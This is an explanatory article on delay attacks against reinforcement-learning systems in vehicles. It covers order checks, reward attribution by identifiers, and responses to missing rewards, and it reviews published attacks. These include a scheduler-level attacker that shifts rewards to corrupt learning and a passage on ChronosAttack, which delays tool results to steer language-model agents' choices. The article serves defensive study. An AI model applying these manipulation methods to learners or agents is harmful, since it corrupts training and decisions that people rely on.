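# Timing guarantees against delay attacks in safety-critical reinforcement learning

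## Real-time reinforcement learning and what a delay attacker can do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most agents practise in games and simulators, which pause while the program computes, but physical surroundings keep changing. The agent has to match each outcome to the action that caused it, which is easy in a simulator but difficult in a vehicle or robot, where the signals come from different sensors and pass through different programs.

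A delay attack targets that matching by changing when authentic data arrive or when the computer processes them, without altering their content. Timing guarantees counter such attacks by assuring that data stay in order, each reward is matched to the step that produced it, measurements are recent, and computations finish on time.

Reinforcement learning on real vehicles is a small but active field. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, gave the first demonstration of a deep reinforcement learning agent driving a real car. Their two-seat electric Renault learned to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road from a single camera, with all computation on board. Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, trained a one-tenth-scale race car directly on the track in about twenty minutes. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in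 Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a full-size race car that learns in stages. With eleven minutes of real driving data, its policy succeeded in 37.5 percent of evaluation episodes, and it failed less often as the data grew.

### A car that learns to keep its lane

A car on a closed test track might choose ten times a second whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. At ten metres a second, it would travel one metre per step.

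The state is what the agent knows at a step, which here is the latest camera image, the speed and the steering angle. The action is the steering command. The reward is a number that scores the step. *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a bonus for speed minus the distance from the centre of the lane, with a penalty of 10 and the end of the episode if the vehicle leaves the track. A simulator can give the agent that distance directly, but a real car has to work it out from the camera and from position data (satellite positioning and motion sensors). *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to explain why the timing of a reward is open to attack. Kendall and colleagues rewarded forward speed and ended the episode when the safety driver took over, which needs no lane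 measurement.

The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. After each step, the software records the state, action, reward and next state as a transition in a replay buffer. The learning program draws random batches from that buffer, so a transition with the wrong reward can harm training repeatedly until newer records replace it.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each transition it applies this update, in the form that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give for an agent that nobody is attacking:

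> Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [ rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The bracket contains the new evidence, which is the reward just earned plus the best total the agent currently expects from the next state onwards. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network but needs the same four ingredients.

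As an invented example, let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9, and suppose the car's current estimate for steering left and its best estimate for the next state are both 2.0. Steering left brings the car back to the centre and earns 0.9, so the bracket comes to 2.7 and the estimate rises to 2.07. Now suppose the update instead receives the reward from two steps earlier, when the car was near the edge and earned −0.5. The bracket comes to 1.3 and the estimate falls to 1.93, so the car values a good correction less because of a reward that was genuine but late.

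The synchrony assumption is that the state, action, reward and next state in one update belong to the same step. The equations label each quantity with a time subscript, but in the running program the update receives four values that do not themselves show when they were measured.

### Five tasks that share a computer

The car's loop consists of five tasks. Sensing captures images and positions. Inference runs the policy on them. Actuation sends the command to the steering motor. Reward computation finds the lane and scores the car's position in it, which it can only do once the car has moved. Learning draws batches and updates the estimates.

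A simple program runs these one after another, so the car waits for the learner. *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot* (Parsaee, Shahriar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this waiting on a robot arm learning to reach for a bean bag, in 100 runs of two hours each. The arm could act every 75 to 80 milliseconds when everything ran in sequence, and every 40 milliseconds when acting, batch sampling and updating ran in separate processes. It also learned faster and earned more reward with separate processes. One of these versions did better than the sequential ones even though it made fewer learning updates, so faster reactions seem to have mattered more than the number of updates.

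Engineers therefore run acting and learning as separate tasks. On Hildisch and colleagues' race car, one onboard processor runs the acting program at 10 steps a second and the training program at 32 updates a second, and copies the new policy from the training program to the acting program once a second. *SmoothRL* (2026) has a robot act and learn in two concurrent processes that share the replay buffer and the network's parameters. But when separate tasks supply the parts of a transition, the system has to match the parts that belong together, and each task can be late for different reasons.

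Research on delay in reinforcement learning covers only part of this problem. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) points out that ordinary algorithms assume the agent sees the current state, decides and acts without delay. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) drops that assumption and distinguishes when the environment generates a state from when the agent observes it and when the agent uses it. It also relies on the result that only the sum of the observation, inference and execution delays matters for choosing actions. That sum does not include reward delay, which *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), a study of several agents learning together, defines but then sets aside. The result is therefore of little use for a learner whose rewards may be assigned to the wrong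 transition.

In a real-time system, the scheduler is the software that decides which task runs on a processor and when. A deadline is the latest time by which a task must finish. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines slack as the deadline minus the finishing time, and tardiness as the amount by which a task overruns. Suppose the car's reward computation takes at most 30 milliseconds without interruption, which is its worst-case execution time. If its deadline is 100 milliseconds and other tasks occupy the processor for the first 80, it can finish as late as 110 milliseconds, with a slack of −10 milliseconds and a tardiness of 10. On a shared computer, the relevant bound is the worst-case response time, which includes such interruptions. A timestamp records the moment of capture or sending as read from some clock, so its accuracy depends on that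 clock.

Learning makes these bounds harder to keep because training time changes as the agent improves and its episodes grow longer. The system in *R3* (Li, Samanta and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the size of each training batch to meet deadlines on a robot's own computer. Delays can also occur without an attacker. Liu, Wagle and colleagues (2024) found in *Autonomy Today* that CUDA, the software layer that runs neural networks on NVIDIA graphics processors, can delay tasks without any bound, and traced a failure in a real autonomous vehicle under test to such delays.

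### What counts as a delay attack

The most careful definition of a delay attack comes from *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues, 2026), which studies control signals for devices such as solar inverters and heat pumps. In a delay attack, the attacker holds back a message and delivers it later, exactly once and unmodified. The attacker delivers the message more than once in a replay attack and never delivers it in a denial-of-service attack. The same idea applies within a single computer, where an attacker can hold back a computation instead of a message.

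A delay attack makes data late but leaves them intact, so they pass an integrity check. Such a check can in principle catch reward poisoning and forged observations, because both alter the data. In Zhang and colleagues' reward-poisoning attack, the agent receives rₜ + δₜ in place of rₜ. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attackers who add small, carefully chosen distortions to what the agent sees.

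A late reward, though, has the same effect on the update as a poisoned one. If the learner gets the reward from k steps ago, the result is the same as adding δₜ = rₜ₋ₖ − rₜ to the current reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning still converges to the best policy if every δₜ stays below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap, over all states, between the values of the best and second-best actions. With γ at 0.9, this limit is a twentieth of the gap. A reward that changes slowly may stay under the limit when it arrives one step late. The lane-keeping car's penalty of 10 will not, because the gap would have to exceed 200, and a car that usually earns about 1 per step can expect a discounted total of only about 10.

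Timing side channels use the same clock readings to infer secrets. An observer measures how long computations take, or when they run, without delaying anything. Sain, Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, worry about schedules so regular that an observer can work out when the safety-critical tasks run. Such a leak can help an attacker prepare a delay attack, and Sarkar and colleagues assume that their attacker can read the learner's memory through a side channel but cannot write to it.

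### Where the attacker may sit

On the network, the attacker needs to control a link between the sender and the receiver. Encryption does little to prevent delays. Stoll and colleagues found that TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, sets no limit on how long a message may take, and that some permitted configurations of the German system would let an attacker hold a command for up to 48 hours. The attacker cannot read the command, so they have to use packet size and timing to guess which packet carries it. The German system does not use machine learning, but TLS has the same gap for any traffic, and a delay of a tenth of a second is enough to cause problems for the car on the test track.

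A competing task is a program that takes processor time, memory or bandwidth needed by driving software on the same computer. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) summarises *Chronos*, an attack that used competing tasks without special privileges to disturb perception and control loops, making drones and autonomous vehicles lose control. The attack did not exploit a software flaw.

An attacker in the scheduler has more precise control and can choose which computation to delay. Sarkar and colleagues study this case and note that ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, lets users replace the component that schedules computations, with few security checks. In their experiments, delayed rewards kept agents from learning two Atari games.

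An attacker can also target the clock, which is subtler because the data may arrive on time with only their timestamps wrong. In a list of threats to time protocols for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Mizrahi lists packet delay separately from manipulation, spoofing and replay. *SoK* (2025), a review of digital clock security, adds that authentication for the widely used Precision Time Protocol leaves one message header field unprotected, the one that corrects for network delay.

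Finally, the attacker may control only what the sensors see. Gu and colleagues survey inputs that look ordinary but are slow to process, such as images that make an object detector propose thousands of phantom objects and then sort through them. This is not a pure delay attack, because the attacker alters that one input, but all the work queued behind it is authentic and late. It is still unclear how practical these attacks are. Gu and colleagues report an independent evaluation of four of them, in which none transferred from one version of the detector to another and each of three defences removed the surplus detections. All of this work concerns perception systems.

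### Harm to the policy and harm to the drive

An attack on a fixed policy causes bad actions only while it lasts, but an attack during learning changes the policy, so the car keeps driving badly after the attack ends. A car that learns as it drives is vulnerable to both effects, because a late camera frame spoils the current steering command and may also enter the replay buffer used for training.

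The clearest recent numbers for a fixed policy come from *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026), which tested driving policies in the CARLA simulator. The attacker could replace either the camera image or the numerical readings (speed and planned route) with the version from ten steps earlier, at most 30 times in an episode of up to 50 steps. One policy, trained with the common algorithm PPO, collided in 6.8 percent of episodes without interference and in 35.6 percent under attack. When the delays came at random moments and hit one randomly chosen stream at a time, the collision rate was 4.0 percent, no higher than without interference, so a test using only such delays would have missed the policy's vulnerability. Random delays to both streams at once raised the rate to 12.0 percent.

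Some of these substitutions are replays under Stoll and colleagues' strict definition, since the old frame may already have reached the policy on time. Replays exploit the same weakness as delays. Xiong and Chang explain that software that combines sensor streams pairs data whose reported timestamps are close together, but cannot tell whether the data were actually captured close together.

### Five questions for a guarantee

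A timing guarantee can answer one or more of these questions, and an answer to one is not an answer to the next.

1. In what order? An order guarantee assures that the car uses its rewards in the sequence in which it produced them. They can still all arrive one step late.
2. For which step? An attribution guarantee assures that each reward goes to the step that earned it. It allows the reward to come late, provided the transition waits for it.
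3. How old? Freshness is how little time has passed between an event on the road and the use of data about it. Consistency is how closely the data in one computation agree in their capture times. An image and a position fix that are both a second old agree perfectly and describe a stretch of road ten metres back.
4. By when? A deadline limits when a task finishes. An inference task can meet every deadline on stale images.
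5. Enforced by whom? Something has to keep the order, read the clock and share out the processor. If the ordinary scheduler does all three and the attacker controls the scheduler, the other four answers are worth little. Some designs therefore move the enforcement into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system.

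## Order, and why rewards in the right sequence can still mislead

The simplest defence against late rewards is to reject any that arrive out of sequence. Each reward carries a timestamp, and the learner accepts a reward only if its timestamp is later than that of the last reward it used. This takes one stored number and one comparison per reward. Sarkar and colleagues tested this check in their 2022 experiments on delayed rewards and treat it as a minimal protection that is easy to add. The timestamps must be secure, since an attacker who can rewrite them can make any order look right.

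### What the check rules out

Number the car's transitions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let τₙ be the timestamp, counted in steps, of the reward that the learner puts into transition n. The order guarantee is then

> τₙ₊₁ > τₙ for every n

If the learner uses each transition once, as soon as it is complete, rewards are in order when their timestamps increase from one update to the next. With a replay buffer, updates jump back and forth in time even without interference, so the learner has to check the order earlier, when it attaches a reward to a transition.

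The inequality rules out swapping two rewards. It also rules out reusing a reward, because a copy's timestamp is no later than the original's. It permits missing rewards, since the sequence 1, 2, 5, 6 is increasing, and it permits late ones. The attribution guarantee would require τₙ = n. A stream with τₙ = n − 1 satisfies the inequality at every step but never meets that requirement.

The check can even help an attacker slightly. Suppose the attacker holds back reward 5 until the learner has used reward 6. The check then rejects reward 5, and the learner loses a genuine reward. If the learner matches rewards to transitions by counting, it has also assigned reward 6 to transition 5, and it will assign every later reward one transition too early. An engineer can detect this by requiring consecutive timestamps, so that a missing reward raises an alarm. But an attacker can still delay every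 reward without removing any, which would not trigger the alarm.

### Braking and coasting

Suppose the car on the test track is rolling towards a stop line and can either brake, which earns +1, or coast, which earns −1. To keep the arithmetic short, let both estimates start at 0, set the learning rate α to 0.5, and set γ to 0 so that the estimates cover only the immediate reward. Each update then moves an estimate halfway towards the reward that arrives:

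> Q(a) ← 0.5 Q(a) + 0.5 r

The agent alternates between the two actions, coasting first. When rewards arrive on time, two updates per action bring the value of braking to 0.75 and the value of coasting to −0.75, which is what the car should learn. Now an attacker delivers every reward one step late.

| Step | Action | Reward earned | Reward delivered | Timestamp of delivered reward | Estimate after the update |
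|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coast | −1 | none | – | no update |
| 2 | brake | +1 | −1 | 1 | braking −0.5 |
| 3 | coast | −1 | +1 | 2 | coasting 0.5 |
| 4 | brake | +1 | −1 | 3 | braking −0.75 |
| 5 | coast | −1 | +1 | 4 | coasting 0.75 |

The timestamps run 1, 2, 3, 4 with no gaps, so the sequence check passes. But the learner now values coasting at 0.75 and braking at −0.75, when braking should have the higher value. This fits the limit that Zhang and colleagues proved for poisoned rewards. With γ at 0 and a difference of 2 between the two actions' true values, Q-learning is guaranteed to tolerate reward changes of less than 1, but the delay changes each reward by 2.

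The car does not discover the mistake even when it starts acting on these estimates. Suppose that from step 6 onwards it always picks the action with the higher estimate. It coasts, and the −1s that arrive lower the estimate for coasting until braking has the higher estimate at step 9, so the car brakes. The reward that arrives at step 9 is the −1 from coasting at step 8, which lowers the estimate for braking further. At step 10 the car goes back to coasting and receives the +1 for having braked at step 9. The same thing happens at steps 15 and 22. Because the car never brakes twice in a row, it never receives a reward for braking while it is braking.

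The reversal in the table depends on the strict alternation. If the agent instead chooses independently at random at every step, the late reward has nothing to do with the action it ends up attached to. Let p be the probability of braking. Whatever the agent is doing now, the reward from the step before is +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so both actions receive the same average reward:

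> p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

With a fair coin, the shift makes that average 0 for both braking and coasting, so the rewards no longer indicate which action is better. The estimates still fluctuate because the learning rate is large, but more data doesn't give either action an advantage.

Actions in real driving usually persist more than coin flips do. A car that is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later. Suppose the agent repeats its last action with probability q, and that it brakes and coasts equally often overall. If rewards arrive one step late, braking receives 2q − 1 on average and coasting receives the negative of that. The signal is fully reversed at q = 0 and disappears at q = 0.5, but 80 percent of it remains at q = 0.9. With q = 0.9, each further step of delay multiplies the remaining signal by 0.8, so a delay of eight steps leaves about 17 percent. The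 harm from a delay therefore depends on its length relative to how quickly behaviour changes.

### An attacker in the scheduler

Sarkar and colleagues presented their attacks at GameSec, a conference on game theory and security. Their attacker has taken over the scheduler and decides when the reward computation runs, which determines the reward the learner has when it completes a transition. They model this as a small store of past rewards. At each step the attacker adds the current reward to the store and may release a different one instead, but no reward may be more than eight steps late. For the car on the test track, eight steps would be eight metres of road.

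The attacker can read the current Q-network and the latest transition from the learner's memory. A Q-learning update is a fixed calculation, so this access lets the attacker estimate how each stored reward would affect the learner before choosing one.

Sarkar and colleagues compared attacks with and without a sequence check. Without the check, the attacker can drop rewards or release them in any order. The check limits the attacker to shifting them, because releasing a reward makes every older one in the store useless. The attacker can still let rewards accumulate, discard some of the oldest (the limit was four in the experiments) and release the rest in order. The learner then attaches genuine rewards, in sequence, to the wrong transitions.

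The attacker in these experiments is also a reinforcement learning agent. Both it and the learner it attacks use Double DQN, a version of deep Q-learning that reduces overestimates by picking the best next action with one network and valuing it with another. Whether an attack has worked only becomes clear after the learner has finished training, so Sarkar and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute score at every step.

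In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the learner to end up with a bad policy, and this score rises when the released reward pushes the learner towards the actions with its lowest current value estimates. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the learner to take a particular action in particular situations, and the score is positive if the release moved the learner's policy closer to doing so.

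They also tried two much cruder attackers that don't need to read the learner's memory. One releases a random reward from the store at each step, and the other delays every reward by exactly eight steps.

### Pong and Breakout

The learner played two Atari games, Pong and Breakout, from screen images. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21. In Breakout, the player earns points by knocking out bricks. After each training episode, Sarkar and colleagues measured the learner's score in separate test episodes.

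Normal training worked well in both Pong and Breakout. Under free reordering, the learner scored near −21 in Pong, losing almost every point, and close to zero in Breakout. Random and fixed delays did nearly as much damage as the trained attacker. Doubling the maximum delay from 8 to 16 steps barely lowered the scores further.

Sarkar and colleagues also started with a network that had already learned the game. Its score collapsed as training continued with mistimed rewards, and the crude attackers were again enough to cause this. This matters for vehicles because the sensible way to train one is to start in a simulator and continue on the road.

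With the sequence check, the trained attacker still held the learner to about −20 in Pong, so the check improved the score by roughly one point per game. In Breakout the score stayed far below that of normal training. Random shifts were also very harmful, although here the trained attacker did noticeably better than the random one, and its lead grew during training. The check made the attack's success depend more on the attacker's skill, but it didn't protect the learner.

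The fixed-delay attacker would pass this check, because rewards that all arrive eight steps late are still in order. This is the braking example with a delay of eight steps instead of one. In Pong and Breakout, this attack did about as much damage as free reordering.

Targeted attacks were harder. Sarkar and colleagues tried to make the learner stand still in situations where a well-trained network would have moved, and counted how often it stood still. The trained attacker clearly beat the crude ones in both games and improved with more training, while the crude ones stayed at chance level or got slightly worse. A simple hand-written rule also worked well. It released the highest stored reward when the learner favoured standing still in one of those situations, and the lowest when it didn't. A longer maximum delay did not change the success rate. With the sequence check on, the trained attacker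 still succeeded more often than random shifts.

The braking example suggests why steering a learner towards a particular action is harder than disrupting its learning. Almost any mismatch between actions and rewards can erase the signal, but to create a false signal in favour of one action, the attacker has to attach good rewards to that action in particular. This requires knowing what the learner is doing, which an attacker with read access to the learner's memory can find out.

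### How far two games can carry the argument

An attacker who controls the scheduler and can read the learner's memory has so much access that they might not bother with delayed rewards. Read access hardly matters for the untargeted results, however, because random delays worked about as well. Those results do require control over the reward stream throughout training. Sarkar and colleagues don't report what happens if only one reward in a hundred is late. They also exchanged the rewards inside the training loop of an emulator, so they only assume that an attacker could take over a real robot's scheduler.

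The evidence also covers only two games and one family of algorithms, and most of the results appear as curves, with only a few approximate scores in the text. Later summaries can make the results look more exact than they are. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the targeted attack succeeded in 75 percent of target states, a figure that Sarkar and colleagues don't state in their text. The survey also classes the attack as black-box, meaning the attacker can't see inside the learner, but the attacker reads the learner's Q-network.

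An older experiment points the other way. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) also delayed every reward by a fixed number of steps, but in simulated control tasks with no attacker. The agents had to swing up a pole on a cart or make a walker, a four-legged robot or a humanoid walk. Two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, were each trained for 30,000 episodes per task with five random seeds. On the simpler tasks, performance dropped significantly only when the delay reached about 100 steps. Late observations and actions did more harm than late rewards. Only the humanoid got worse quickly when its rewards were late.

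A fixed delay of eight steps ruined Pong, while much longer ones did little harm to the simpler robots. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that the learner can still credit a late reward to the action that led to it. The smoothness of walking and balancing may have helped, because a reward from a few steps ago is often close to the current one, much as it is when the agent usually repeats its last action. D4PG may also have helped, because it adds up the rewards of several steps in each update, so a slightly late reward may still be counted in the sum for the action that earned it.

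Pong has neither advantage. Almost every step earns 0, and each point is a single +1 or −1. Eight steps later the rally is over and the screen looks much the same whichever side won, so the +1s and −1s probably get attached to similar-looking states and cancel out. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, but they make it doubtful that short reward delays are always as destructive as they were in the two Atari games.

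A driving agent may resemble both cases. A reward for speed and lane position changes gradually from one step to the next, as in the walking tasks. The penalty of 10 for leaving the track comes all at once, like a lost point in Pong, on the last step of an episode. If the penalty arrives one step late and the learner pairs rewards with transitions in order of arrival, it assigns the penalty to the first step of the next episode. By then the car is back in the middle of its lane, so the learner penalizes whatever the car does there. The sequence check doesn't detect the error because the rewards are still in order. No published experiment has tested this on a driving agent.

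Sarkar and colleagues gave the learner secure timestamps but used them only to check that each reward was later than the one before, and this defence failed. The learner could also have matched the timestamps to the transitions to identify which step each reward came from, which would have exposed every shift. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on order alone, but not against secure timestamps.

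### Since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments in 2025 or 2026, or a direct follow-up with a learning agent. Research on reward attacks has continued, but mostly with attackers who alter the reward's value, as in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026). Broad robustness tests also leave out delayed rewards. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 algorithms designed for difficult conditions across 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, but its timing tests only delay observations and actions and vary the control period.

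The closest recent attack targets agents that don't learn from rewards. *ChronosAttack* (Moafi and Vashagh, 2026) studies language-model agents that call several tools at once and read each result as it arrives. The attacker delays authentic results to change the order in which the model reads them. In one task, a model chose between three tree-planting programmes using four reports. It chose the programme favoured by the equity report in all 30 trials when that report came last, but never when it came first.

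Moafi and Vashagh also tested a defence that amounts to an order guarantee: wait for all the results and present them in a fixed order. This stops the attacker from choosing the order, but the fixed order can still sway the model. Of the four defences they tried, only one, which summarises each result separately before the model compares them, consistently prevented large increases in how often the model made the choice the attacker wanted. The experiments replayed results in different orders instead of delaying live tools. No task had an objectively correct option, so the experiments measure how far an attacker can move a decision, not how often the decision is wrong. They support the point about order only by analogy, since a language model that reads its evidence in a bad sequence has a different problem from a learner that credits the wrong action.

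Sarkar and colleagues end by suggesting hardware support to assure that a state and a reward belong together. They expect that defences will often need it, which makes sense if the attacker controls the scheduler, because the scheduler can also delay the checking software. They also suggest developing learners that need less synchrony, so that safety depends less on special hardware.

Theorists have made some progress on learners of that kind, but they usually assume that the learner knows where late feedback belongs. In *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), an adversary fixes both the losses (the negative counterpart of rewards) and their delays before learning starts. The delays can be arbitrarily long, and the algorithm depends only on the total delay. But losses stay tied to the episode they came from, however late they arrive. *Reinforcement Learning with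 Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) relaxes this assumption by considering a learner that sees only the total of reward components from different times.

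## Attribution, or matching each reward to the step that earned it

A late reward does little harm if the learner can match it to the step that earned it. The attribution guarantee requires each transition the learner trains on to contain the reward from its own step, however late that reward arrives. It does not cover transitions the learner never trains on, so an attacker can block half of the rewards without violating it.

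### Carrying an identifier through one step

Suppose the car on the test track is about to begin step 40 of its twelfth run. An attribution mechanism could work as follows.

1. When the camera captures an image, the sensing software gives it an identifier made of the run number and a step counter, here 12-40. It stores the image and the position data under that identifier.
2. Inference picks an action from the stored data and passes the identifier on with the steering command. The learner opens a transition labelled 12-40, with the state and action filled in and the reward missing.
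3. The car moves. Measurement 12-41 ends step 40 and begins step 41, so the learner records it as the next state.
4. The reward task receives the identifier 12-40, fetches the stored measurement 12-41 and scores the car's position in the lane.
5. The reward task sends the learner the score, the identifier and an authentication code, which is a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The code covers the score and the identifier together, so nobody without the key can move a genuine score to another step.
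6. The learner checks the code, finds the waiting transition and confirms that it has no reward yet. Only then does the transition enter the replay buffer.

The mechanism now assigns a late penalty for leaving the track to the last step of the run that earned it, instead of the first step of the next run. It counts steps and doesn't use a clock, so an attacker gains nothing here by tampering with one.

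Web services already match rewards this way. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which learns, for example, which news story to show a reader. The service gives each decision a key, logs the reader's details and the chosen story when it makes the decision, and adds the click when a report with the same key arrives. On the MSN homepage the service handled thousands of requests a second, so ten steps a second should not be a problem. But the keys are meant to handle late and scattered data, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test them against an attacker.

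### Late, but in the right place

Identifiers prevent a delay from putting a reward into the wrong transition if three conditions hold: the identifiers are authentic, the reward task uses the data of the identified step, and the learner waits for the match before it updates. A delay can still postpone an update.

In the earlier braking example, rewards that arrived one step late left the learner valuing coasting at 0.75 and braking at −0.75. If each reward carries an identifier for the step that earned it, the same four deliveries give −0.75 for coasting and 0.75 for braking, the same values as in training without an attack but one step later. A delay of eight steps would leave eight transitions waiting for their rewards, which is less than a second of driving. These figures come from arithmetic, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this matching on a learning agent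 under a delay attack.

The first premise is hard to secure because an attacker who can read the learner's memory, like the one in Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, can also read a secret key stored there. If the attacker can also send messages, they can use the key to produce valid codes for rewards they have relabelled. The key should therefore be stored where the side channel does not reach, ideally in a trusted execution environment. The timing of the numbering also matters, because if the attacker holds back a camera image before the software numbers it, the identifier will be consistent throughout but the image will be old, which is a failure of freshness.

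The third premise, waiting, means that no transition enters the replay buffer with an empty or provisional reward. But even correctly matched rewards can temporarily bias the learner if some kinds arrive faster than others. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of "clickbait" articles, which the system can favour for a while because their clicks arrive quickly. To prevent this, they hold every record for the same fixed time, ten minutes on MSN, before releasing it to the learner. If the car held every transition for one second, an attacker would achieve nothing by delaying only the good rewards for less than a second.

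### A correct identifier on the wrong measurement

An ordinary programming choice can break the second premise. A reward task may be written to read the newest measurement whenever it runs, which works as long as it runs on time. Suppose the attacker delays the task for step 40 until measurement 12-44 has arrived. The task then scores the car's position from that measurement and labels the score 12-40. The identifier, sensor data and authentication code are all genuine, but the score describes the car three steps too late.

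With a one-step delay, this brings back the reversal in the braking example. The task that should score coasting doesn't run until after the car has braked, so it reads the newer measurement and returns +1. The learner then credits that +1 to coasting.

Agarwal and colleagues warn of the same fault in web services. A program may store a reference to a database entry instead of its value, and another process may update the entry before the learner reads it. This happens by accident on a website, but an attacker in the scheduler can cause it at will. Sarkar and colleagues exchanged finished rewards in their experiments, so their results don't show how much damage a late read of the newest value would do.

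The reward task can solve this problem by reading the stored measurement. Storage is finite, however, so new measurements eventually overwrite old ones. If the car keeps its last 50 measurements, or five seconds of driving, measurement 91 overwrites measurement 41. If an attacker delays the reward task for longer than that, the task will read a newer measurement from the same slot. It therefore has to compare the identifier stored there with the one it expects, and report the reward as missing if they differ.

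The recorded action can be wrong as well. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place and override the learned choice, and Agarwal and colleagues note that typical systems then record only the override. On the car, a late steering command has a similar effect. If the motor is still carrying out the command from step 39 during step 40, the reward for step 40 is correct but the recorded action did not earn it. To record the right action, the system would have to get the identifier of the command carried out from the motor controller.

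### Withholding the good rewards

Even if all three premises hold, the attacker can still choose which rewards to withhold. Suppose braking now earns a reward of +2 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5, and coasting always earns 0, so the car should brake. If the attacker withholds every +2, the learner receives only −1s for braking and learns to coast, even though every reward it used was genuine and matched to the correct step.

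The attacker does not need to withhold all of them. If w is the share of +2s that they withhold, the average of the braking rewards that arrive is

> (1 − 2w) / (2 − w)

This is 0.5 when w is 0 and falls to 0 when w is one half. Withholding half of the +2s, a quarter of all braking rewards, erases the advantage of braking, and withholding more makes coasting look better.

Withholding a random quarter of the rewards instead would leave the average at 0.5, which is an improvement over the order check. In Pong and Breakout, random delays were about as destructive as carefully chosen ones, but against a learner that matches rewards to steps, the attacker has to know which rewards are good.

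In *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021), Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues studied this problem without an attacker. A bandit is a simplified learning problem with no changing state, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions. In their version, a reward's delay may depend on its value and may be infinite. They simulated three actions over 60,000 rounds, delaying the best action's good rewards and the other two actions' bad rewards by 5,000 rounds. Successive elimination, a standard algorithm that tries all actions equally and discards those that look clearly worse, discarded the best action. UCB, another standard algorithm, favoured the worse actions early on and never made up the loss.

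This is the closest experiment to selective withholding, although it involves neither driving nor an attacker who adapts. Lancewicki and colleagues' own algorithm did better. It computes two averages for each action, an optimistic one that counts every missing reward as the best possible value and a pessimistic one that counts it as the worst. It discards an action only if its optimistic average is below another action's pessimistic average, with a margin for chance.

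If every +2 is missing, this method puts the value of braking between −1 and 0.5. Coasting's 0 lies inside that range, so the learner doesn't reject braking but can't confirm that it is better. If only +2s are missing, and they make up a share m of all braking rewards, the pessimistic estimate is 0.5 − 3m. Ignoring chance variation, this estimate stays above coasting's 0, which confirms that braking is better, only while fewer than one in six braking rewards are missing.

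A better algorithm would not remove this limit entirely. Lancewicki and colleagues consider two actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and whose average rewards differ by Δ. They prove that delaying a fraction 2Δ of the rewards can make the case where the first action is better look identical to the case where the second is better, until the delayed rewards arrive. If those rewards never arrive, the learner cannot find out which action is better.

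### What to do when a reward is missing

A learner cannot wait forever for a reward, so the engineer must decide what happens when the time limit passes. The table shows four possible responses for the case where every +2 for braking is missing.

| Response | Apparent average for braking | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | −1 | choose which rewards the learner sees |
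| Fill in a reward of 0 | −0.5 | the same, while hiding that rewards are missing |
| Halt learning | stays at its last value | freeze the policy |
| Raise a fault | stays at its last value | interrupt the drive, in plain view |

Skipping steps with missing rewards is the obvious choice and is harmless if rewards go missing by chance. The Decision Service instead fills in a default, such as 0, when no click arrives in time. This is nearly right for a news site, where a missing click usually means that the reader did not click, but a missing lane score doesn't indicate where the car was. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) addresses another problem with such defaults, which is that the learner cannot tell how much feedback is missing when a zero may be either a real reward or a missing one.

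Halting learning keeps false lessons out of the policy, and the car can continue to drive on what it has already learned. But halting differs from skipping the step only if learning stays halted until the reward arrives or an engineer has investigated. A learner that pauses, drops the step and continues has still skipped it. Staying halted lets an attacker stop all learning by withholding a single reward.

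A fault also alerts whoever supervises the car and may stop the car. This suits a test track with a safety driver. On a public road, an attacker could do harm just by triggering faults that stop the car, so a fault in the learning system should probably not cause an emergency stop.

A practical design might tolerate a few missing rewards and halt when the share of rewards missing for any action passes a limit. In the braking example, that limit would have to be below one in six. But such a limit fails for rare, large rewards. If a run lasts 200 steps and ends with a penalty of 10 for leaving the track, the penalty is 0.5 percent of the run's rewards. An attacker who withholds it every time removes all direct evidence that leaving the track is bad and stays far below any sensible limit. The learner should therefore require the last reward of each run and accept no data from later runs until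 it arrives.

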